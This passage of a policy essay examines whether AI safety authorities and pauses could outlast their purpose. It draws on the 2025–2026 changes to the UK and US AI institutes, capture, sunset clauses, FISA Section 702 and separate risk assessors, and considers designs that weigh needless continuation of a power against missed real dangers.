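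The biologists who called for the DNA pause wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they could separate safer ones from more dangerous ones. Germany, by contrast, already had a large movement that wanted to end nuclear power. Politicians there made the suspension permanent even though the government's technical advisers, the Reactor Safety Commission, had reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. A pause on AI could last too long in the same way, even if officials didn't exaggerate anything.

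Bostrom lists a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. He does not estimate how likely this is, but he explains how it could happen even if each decision seemed reasonable. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and in their forties, and would personally gain from waiting 20 years for safer AI. After 20 years, a new group of healthy people in their forties will be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

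Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, so the danger depends on who imposes the pause. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work, but its pause ends when one of them catches up. A government can keep a moratorium going for longer. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful than if it comes from specialists' practical judgment. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

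Supporters of a pause reply that they always meant a global pause to end when countries agree that AI can proceed safely, or agree to take the remaining risk, rather than on a fixed date. They also say that a well-designed pause would stop work on chips and algorithms, so there would be no sudden jump when it ended. Scher and colleagues' proposal would do part of this by tracking chips and outlawing some research.

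The reply deals with the problem of proof, because governments can accept a risk that nobody has shown to be zero. It does not explain how they would agree to do so. If ending the pause required every major power's consent, a country that benefited from delay could prolong the pause, but if any major power could leave, one impatient government could end it for everybody. An authority that controlled test results would have great influence over such talks. But the governments would also weigh their military position, their economies and one another's honesty, and they might extend or abandon the pause for reasons unrelated to the authority's warnings.

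### Pressure for less control

AI companies would lose a great deal under a strict authority, and unlike the marijuana smokers of 1937, they can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and their own research. Governments also worry about falling behind rival countries. Rivalry gives the leading country a reason to resist limits, though a country that is behind may want limits on the leader.

These pressures could close an authority while the danger was still growing. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were most at risk of being closed sometime in their first dozen years. An authority created well before the most dangerous systems arrived would have to justify its existence during those years by warning about harms that had not happened yet.

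The same pressures could also leave the authority in place but serving the companies it regulates, a failure known as *capture*. Staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, and testers may need a company's cooperation. The UK Parliament committee that asked about the Hugging Face break-in also expressed concern that a former AI adviser to the prime minister had taken a global lobbying role.

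An authority captured by large AI companies might still find new risks. Those companies can afford expensive licenses that would ruin a small competitor, so they might welcome warnings about models that their competitors give away free. Observers who expect a captured authority to play down risks could miss the capture, because officials would still be issuing warnings and gaining powers.

### Ministers renamed two institutes

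No government has yet created an AI safety authority with the powers that Scher and colleagues describe. The closest bodies with a track record are the institutes that Britain and the United States set up in November 2023 to test advanced AI. Both governments changed their institutes' names and missions in 2025.

Britain acted first, on February 14, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

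In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, and that he had launched the criminal misuse team. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, supported the change and said that the institute had focused on security from the start. Hogarth or his staff may have suggested parts of the change privately, but the public record shows the minister giving the orders.

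The political setting also suggests that the staff did not drive the change. Earlier that week, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (Axios, 2025). Kyle called AI a technology "to supercharge, not suppress" in a statement to Axios. The government announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic on the same day. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated the change and the partnership as separate decisions, but the timing would worry anyone concerned about capture.

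Security was not a successor threat in the sense used here, because no danger had faded. The institute had worked on weapons and loss of control from the beginning, and Kyle still included possible risks "from the models themselves" in his letter. The new team on crime was a small case of mission creep, although Kyle announced it openly and narrowed the mission in other areas. The biggest change was in how politicians wanted to talk about the subject.

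The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that, "under the direction of President Trump", the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", in effect accusing earlier officials of inflating threats, but he gave no examples.

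CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Lutnick, a politician, had added foreign AI to the dangers the center studied. He had also told the center, which was founded to study AI's dangers, to oppose some of the rules meant to limit those dangers.

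Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The task list partly supports both views. The center would keep testing for the most serious misuse, but for a government that wanted the tests to help American companies compete.

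In both countries, as with NATO, those who controlled the organization decided its new mission. The staff did not openly choose it. The main difference is that NATO's members kept the alliance because they had uses for it, while the American government changed its AI institute partly because it disliked the original purpose.

### What the institutes did in 2026

Officials at CAISI had plenty of new dangers to point to in 2026 if they had wanted to win money or power, but the center nearly disappeared from public view. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director.

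The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

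Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The article documents no case of an altered finding, so capture is only suspected here. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. A company that simply wanted no oversight would probably not do that, though OpenAI might prefer a small federal tester to a strict regulator.

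Some work continued. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test from Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. But the administration relied mainly on the industry. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

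The British institute was much more active. In January a member of the House of Lords quoted its warning that AI could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", according to a record published by Westminster Brief. Citing a worst case without a probability is one sign of threat inflation, but nobody has a reliable probability for this one. The government replied that existing regulators would use the institute's findings, and it did not propose a new authority on that occasion.

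In April the institute found that Anthropic's model Mythos was substantially better at hacking than anything it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned businesses directly in *AI cyber threats* (2026). In October the institute, the Cabinet Office and other bodies announced a package of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The package included changes to the law and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

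Even so, the institute did not gain the power it most obviously lacked, which was to compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote in November that it still had no such power and relied on companies' goodwill. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Testers who depend on goodwill have a reason to stay on good terms with companies, which should make them less inclined to exaggerate risks.

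The institute also did not seem especially eager to alarm legislators. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have been due to oversight or overwork, but officials looking for allies in Parliament would normally answer sooner.

The clearest test came at the end of November, when the AI Security Institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Their main conclusion, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they were "highly uncertain" about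 this. They also thought that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

The directors stated their uncertainty, which counts somewhat in their favor because people who wanted to inflate a threat would have had reason to leave it out. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This may well be true, but future systems will usually be more capable than present ones, so an authority's officials could repeat the statement indefinitely, even after each improvement in safety. If principals treated it as sufficient grounds for control, they would never reach a date when that control should end.

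Burnham responded by calling for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, covering human control, openness and independent checks. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act. So the warning helped the prime minister argue for more control over AI, but the institute did not quickly receive new powers.

The letter's influence is also hard to judge. Burnham had other reasons to act, including what he described as more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office published the directors' letter on the day he announced his plans, so it helped him as well as them. It is difficult to show that principals extend control because of an authority's warnings when they can also read about the dangers in the news.

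### Whether weak bodies tell us about a strong one

The British and American institutes have little of the power that an AI safety authority would have to protect. Neither can forbid a training run or imprison anyone. Their staff would be disappointed to lose a voluntary testing program, but they have no system of licenses, inspectors and penalties to lose. Their restraint in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how more powerful officials would behave.

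Both institutes are also part of larger departments, so a minister can quickly rename them and change their tasks. Congress or Parliament could make an authority much more independent by creating it through legislation. Such a body would probably also be harder to close, judging by Lewis's figures for American agencies. An international authority would be even harder to redirect, because no single government would control it.

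A body that could demand access to every large model would no longer need the companies' goodwill, so it would have less reason to soften its conclusions. It would also know things that those overseeing it did not. The British institute publishes many of its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares models with human experts in chemistry and biology, but an authority that enforced a ban might keep much more of what it knew secret.

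On the other hand, a powerful authority would provoke stronger opposition. Companies that tolerate a small institute finding flaws in their products at public expense would fight a body that could shut down a product worth billions of dollars. The War Production Board is a better precedent than the institutes in one respect, because it closed promptly despite having real power over manufacturers, but everyone could see that the war was over. The institutes' record does show that governments can redirect a body that works on AI's dangers while those dangers are growing, but nobody has yet tested whether they could do the same to an authority with legal independence and control over an entire industry.

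### When permanence is the plan

Some proposals would give the authority a permanent mandate. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for "permanent statutory authorization". The proposal would turn the American institute into an independent agency run by commissioners from both main parties. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would impose a ban. Large data centers and anyone who built an application on a licensed model would also need a license. The agency would prohibit AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, and a board within it could order companies to shut dangerous systems down.

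Congress would have given this agency a mission without an end, so the usual suspicion that officials will invent reasons to outlast their mission does not apply. Most countries have permanent regulators for medicines, and few people think those regulators need to explain why they still exist, because new drugs keep arriving and somebody has to check them. If AI also remains a continuing danger, a permanent agency may be more honest than a supposedly temporary one that renews itself forever. But if the main danger is a single transition to superintelligence that people could eventually make safely, a permanent prohibition would stay in force after it was no longer justified, without any official having to defend it.

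Once the agency's survival was secure, its interest would be in the scope of its powers. ControlAI's regulator would assess threats with its own staff, and its board would define the thresholds and capabilities that required a license. Officials could therefore find a new risk and expand their jurisdiction in response, within limits set by Congress.

Its funding could create a different incentive. ControlAI suggests charging fees to the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. The agency would then lose income if it refused every license or if the industry left the country. It would do best financially if AI seemed dangerous enough to need licenses but safe enough for most applicants to receive them. It might therefore exaggerate modest risks that more licensing could address, and play down a risk so serious that the only answer was to stop development.

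Pressure for control would also come from outside the agency. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the campaign group ControlAI was active in Germany and Canada as well as the United States, where members of both parties had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Such campaigners would have their own reasons to keep the public worried, and the agency's officials could leave much of the warning to them.

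## Arrangements that would weaken the incentive

Legislators who fear an authority would find new risks in order to keep or enlarge its powers can give its officials less reason to want more work, or require them to get someone else's approval before taking it on. Most available arrangements do the second.

### A list of dangers in the law

A legislature can name the dangers an authority may act against, so that its officials need a new law to act against any other. If the invented flood agency's mandate had been "river floods" instead of "water", the engineers would have had to ask the legislature before turning to dam failure. They could still have warned about the dam, but the warning alone would not have given them new powers.

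American surveillance law has a list of this kind. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the agencies could seek information about subjects that included attacks, sabotage, terrorism, foreign spying and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 Congress added the international drug trade by a public vote, which gave opponents a chance to object.

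The same law also shows how a list of dangers can fail. Besides the named dangers, its definition covered information about foreign powers that related to national defense, national security or foreign affairs, which is a broad category. A list of dangers also does not limit the tools used against them. The 2024 act expanded the businesses that had to help to include most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, told Congress that this had vastly expanded the program's potential reach. An AI safety authority could grow in the same way if the law named three dangers but left "developer" undefined.

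Legislators may also list the wrong dangers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments have been terrible at predicting where a technology will go. It cites an American home audio recording law from 1992 that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The paper therefore recommends giving regulators flexible powers. But officials can use those powers to take up a false successor threat as easily as a real one.

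### Assessors who hold no controls

People who estimate a danger have less reason to exaggerate it if a high estimate brings them no power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* applies this idea inside a government project. Before each major step, such as training a new model or first using it internally, a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe. The project's board, leaders and safety teams would decide how to respond.

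The idea of separating risk assessment from risk management comes from an older debate about hazardous chemicals. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, warned against blurring the two. Managers have to judge which costs are worth bearing, and those value judgments can distort the risk estimate or make people distrust it. The council still did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because the groups might stop talking to each other. The AGI proposal does, given the stakes, and suggests weekly meetings to keep the groups in touch.

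The proposal addresses the bias of leaders racing to build AGI, who would like to hear that the risk is low. The bias at issue here is the opposite, because officials whose powers depend on the danger would prefer to hear that it is high. A monitoring team inside an AI safety authority would also lose its jobs if the authority closed, so the assessors would need a different employer and, ideally, a budget that the authority did not control.

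Choosing the board members would be difficult too. The proposal calls for people who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and it cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which familiarity with basic ideas about those risks strongly predicted how the experts perceived them. Choosing members for this familiarity would therefore tend to favor a particular view of the danger. That view may be right, but a legislature seeking a second opinion might hear the same view again.

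Cryptographers provided a good example of separate assessment. On November 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave several of them results about lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and should protect data even from future quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found a new attack on some lattice systems, including the kind behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumors spread for two weeks, including false claims that RSA, an older and widely used system, had been broken.

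The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on November 30, the day Anthropic released the papers. It concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the new standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack's importance was theoretical, because if engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The group expected the attack to improve soon. It still advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort.

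The panel had no power over the standards, so it would not have gained any by declaring an emergency. It also said the danger would become more serious if an improved attack needed fewer resources to break systems people actually use. Officials could repeat "this will probably get worse" every year, but other cryptographers can check the panel's criterion by calculating the resources the next attack needs and comparing them with this one's.

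The separation did not remove every conflict of interest. The panel recommended broader investment in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, which is its members' own field. This may be excellent advice, but one would also expect cryptographers to give it. And the panel could examine the results early only because Anthropic chose to share them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that in early December OpenAI and Anthropic said their other, unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public. Most outside cryptographers had no way to test that claim.

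Separate assessors for AI would need a legal right to see the authority's evidence and to run their own tests, because their agreement would add little if they had only the authority's data. Even with that right, they would have trouble checking claims about systems that nobody had built.

The panel also urged AI companies to report what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack, as well as what they had broken. Three of Anthropic's four papers supported the security of lattice systems. Reporting both kinds of result would also suit an AI safety authority. If it had to publish its all-clears along with its warnings, legislators could see how often it found no danger.

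### Powers that end unless someone renews them

If a power expires by default, people who want it to continue have to win a vote. Federal agencies with sunset clauses have closed more often than others, though most outlasted their first decade. Texas has applied sunset clauses to almost its whole government.

The Texas legislature created its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977. According to the commission's guide (2008), its 12 members examine more than 150 agencies on a 12-year cycle, ask whether each is still needed, and make recommendations to the full legislature. In most cases, the law abolishes an agency under review unless legislators vote to keep it.

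Agencies usually survive sunset reviews. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews of agencies and programs since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about one for every 14 reviews, and abolished another 54 but moved their work elsewhere. Together, that is about one abolition for every six reviews. If each review covered 12 years, Texas abolished about 1.3 percent a year, no faster than the 1.5 percent a year for American federal agencies. The comparison is rough because the count leaves out bodies that Texas closed in other ways.

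The reviews may still have made the surviving agencies better. The commission says it has returned $17 for every $1 it has received since 1985, but it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Savings also do not show whether the state closed agencies whose purpose had ended.

Automatic abolition works badly when everybody needs the agency. In 2009 the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and legislators had to hold a special session to save the department, according to the Texas Comptroller. Lobbyists know such a bill has to pass, so they have a reason to attach other measures to it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favors smaller government, complains that special interests have used the process to increase the state's size and scope. It wants to repeal the provisions that make these bills compulsory.

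Section 702 is a closer parallel to an AI safety authority, because officials describe the danger it addresses largely from secret information. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. Lawmakers used the renewals to amend the program, and in 2024 they wrote the FBI's approval rules for searches of Americans' messages into law. The FBI's count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new law cannot explain all of the fall, since the FBI already had approval rules. Goitein adds that the FBI did not track every search, so the true number may be much higher. Still, the expiry dates gave critics regular chances to demand changes, which they would not have had under a permanent law. Supporters of wider powers had the same chances and used the one in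 2024.

An expiry date makes officials less able to continue a program alone, but it does not make them less inclined to look for reasons to continue it. It can also encourage alarm, because as the date approaches, everyone who wants to keep the power has a reason to describe what might happen without it. The majority report in the House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Reauthorization* (2023) appeared the month before Section 702 was due to expire and called the program America's "most critical national security tool" in its title. In November 2026 three senior officials, including the attorney general, warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would put lives at risk. They may have been right, since the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the program.

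Surveillance powers do sometimes expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, expanded the records that investigators could seek. It lapsed with two other powers in March 2020. The digital rights group EFF reports that lawmakers could not agree on a broader set of reforms, so the lapse did not reflect a judgment that the terrorist threat had ended.

Section 702 ended just as haphazardly. In April 2026, some Republicans who wanted more privacy protections blocked a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, so Congress passed a second short extension, of 45 days, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Democrats then refused to renew the program after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). It expired on June 12. The power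 ended, at least on paper, because of a dispute over an appointment, without anyone having judged the danger to be smaller.

In practice the surveillance continued. A court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps such orders in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Two senior senators had also looked for a way around Congress, asking the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). If a president can restore an expired power alone, the legislature's refusal to renew it has much less effect.

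Legislators could avoid some of these problems by making particular powers of an AI safety authority expire instead of the whole body, so that they could keep its useful work without renewing everything. They could also require a separate vote on each renewal. More than 25 civil society groups asked for something similar in November 2026, when they opposed adding Section 702 to the annual defense bill. A report from independent assessors, due several months before the vote, would mean legislators didn't have to rely only on the authority's warnings.

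### Jobs and budgets that do not depend on continuing

Officials would have less reason to prolong an authority if they lost nothing when it closed. A government could borrow staff from universities and other agencies for fixed terms, with a guaranteed job to return to. It could also set the budget several years ahead, so that reporting that a threat had passed would not lead to a cut the next year.

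An agency may close more readily if its staff have other jobs to return to, but the evidence for this is indirect. The War Production Board used businessmen on leave, many of the Resolution Trust Corporation's staff went back to a permanent agency, and both bodies closed promptly. Outsiders could also see that both had finished their work, however, so it is unclear how much the jobs mattered.

Many people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that an authority would regulate. If the authority borrowed staff from these companies, an official who expected to return to one might be too lenient with it. Short terms would also leave the authority less experienced and more dependent on what companies told it. A fixed budget would let the authority report that a danger had passed without losing funding, but it might be too small if a real danger suddenly grew.

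Rewards for closing need particular care. If closure would cost an official $75,000 in lost pay while they looked for another job, severance of the same amount would make them financially indifferent to it, but a bonus of $500,000 would give them a strong reason to declare the danger over. An official's all-clear is useful mainly because it goes against their interest, and with such a bonus it no longer would. The government could hold back part of the bonus for several years and cancel it if the danger returned, but the official would lose nothing if the danger returned after the last payment.

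Paying assessors to keep their standards steady might be better. Supervisors could mix old cases, with the dates removed, in with the new ones and reward assessors who judged them as before. In the experiments with colored dots, even a small incentive for consistency reduced the shift in people's judgments. But assessors could still be consistently too alarmed, and no salary arrangement would do much to change the mind of someone who joined because they were afraid of AI.

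### The price of making continuation harder

Each of these arrangements could also stop an authority from responding to a real new threat. A list of threats may omit it, assessors may miss it, a power may expire just before it appears, and experts on loan may already have returned to their usual jobs.

The invented figures used earlier to compare warnings can show the size of the trade-off. Of 1,000 suspected dangers, 300 are real. The interested agency warns of 95 percent of the real dangers and 60 percent of the unreal ones, while the disinterested assessor warns of 90 percent of the real dangers and 10 percent of the unreal ones. Suppose the two bodies make their mistakes independently, and a power continues only if whichever body or bodies the rule requires give a warning.

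| Whose warning keeps the power going | Continued for an unreal danger | Ended despite a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's | 420 | 15 |
| The assessor's | 70 | 30 |
| Both are needed | 42 | 44 |
| Either is enough | 448 | 2 |

Relying on the assessor instead of the agency avoids 350 needless continuations but misses 15 more real dangers. The change is worth making unless missing a real danger is more than about 23 times as harmful as a needless continuation. It probably isn't for AI-assisted fraud, but it might be far more harmful than that for a system that could kill everybody. In that case, legislators should keep a power if either body thinks it necessary, even though it would usually be unnecessary.

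The right default therefore depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would let the project's board take reversible decisions by simple majority but require a larger majority for irreversible ones, including a decision to resume training after a pause. This rule puts the burden on those who want restrictions to end, the reverse of expiry by default. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, any two of them could prolong a pause indefinitely. They could do so in good faith, since the paper accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025.

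A legislature could use both rules, letting licensing and inspection powers expire unless it renewed them but keeping a ban on the most dangerous step until legislators voted to lift it. The ban would then be the power most likely to outlive its purpose, so it would need the narrowest definition and the most frequent independent assessment. For the powers that expire, a delay like the nine months that followed the repeal of Section 702 would protect the public if an unrelated quarrel blocked renewal.

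For a danger outside the list, the law could give officials emergency power for a few months, which they could not renew themselves. Congress tried a short grant of power in August 2007, when it passed a 180-day surveillance law. The law expired in February 2008, but that July Congress replaced it with the act that contained Section 702, which lasted almost 18 years. A short deadline means legislators must decide again, but they may well give officials more power.

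Keeping the assessors when the controls expire would also help. Winter and Bullock point out that governments take years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a legislature that dismissed everyone after one danger would respond slowly to the next. Permanent assessors could watch for new dangers without the power to restrict anyone, and legislators could restore the controls if the evidence justified it.

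That would still leave a permanent staff with a reason to seem useful. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing, because even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify the cost. They accept that most of this work would become redundant if AI progress stalled. But while progress continued, officials could use the same argument every year to defend any budget, so legislators would also need to limit the assessors' spending.
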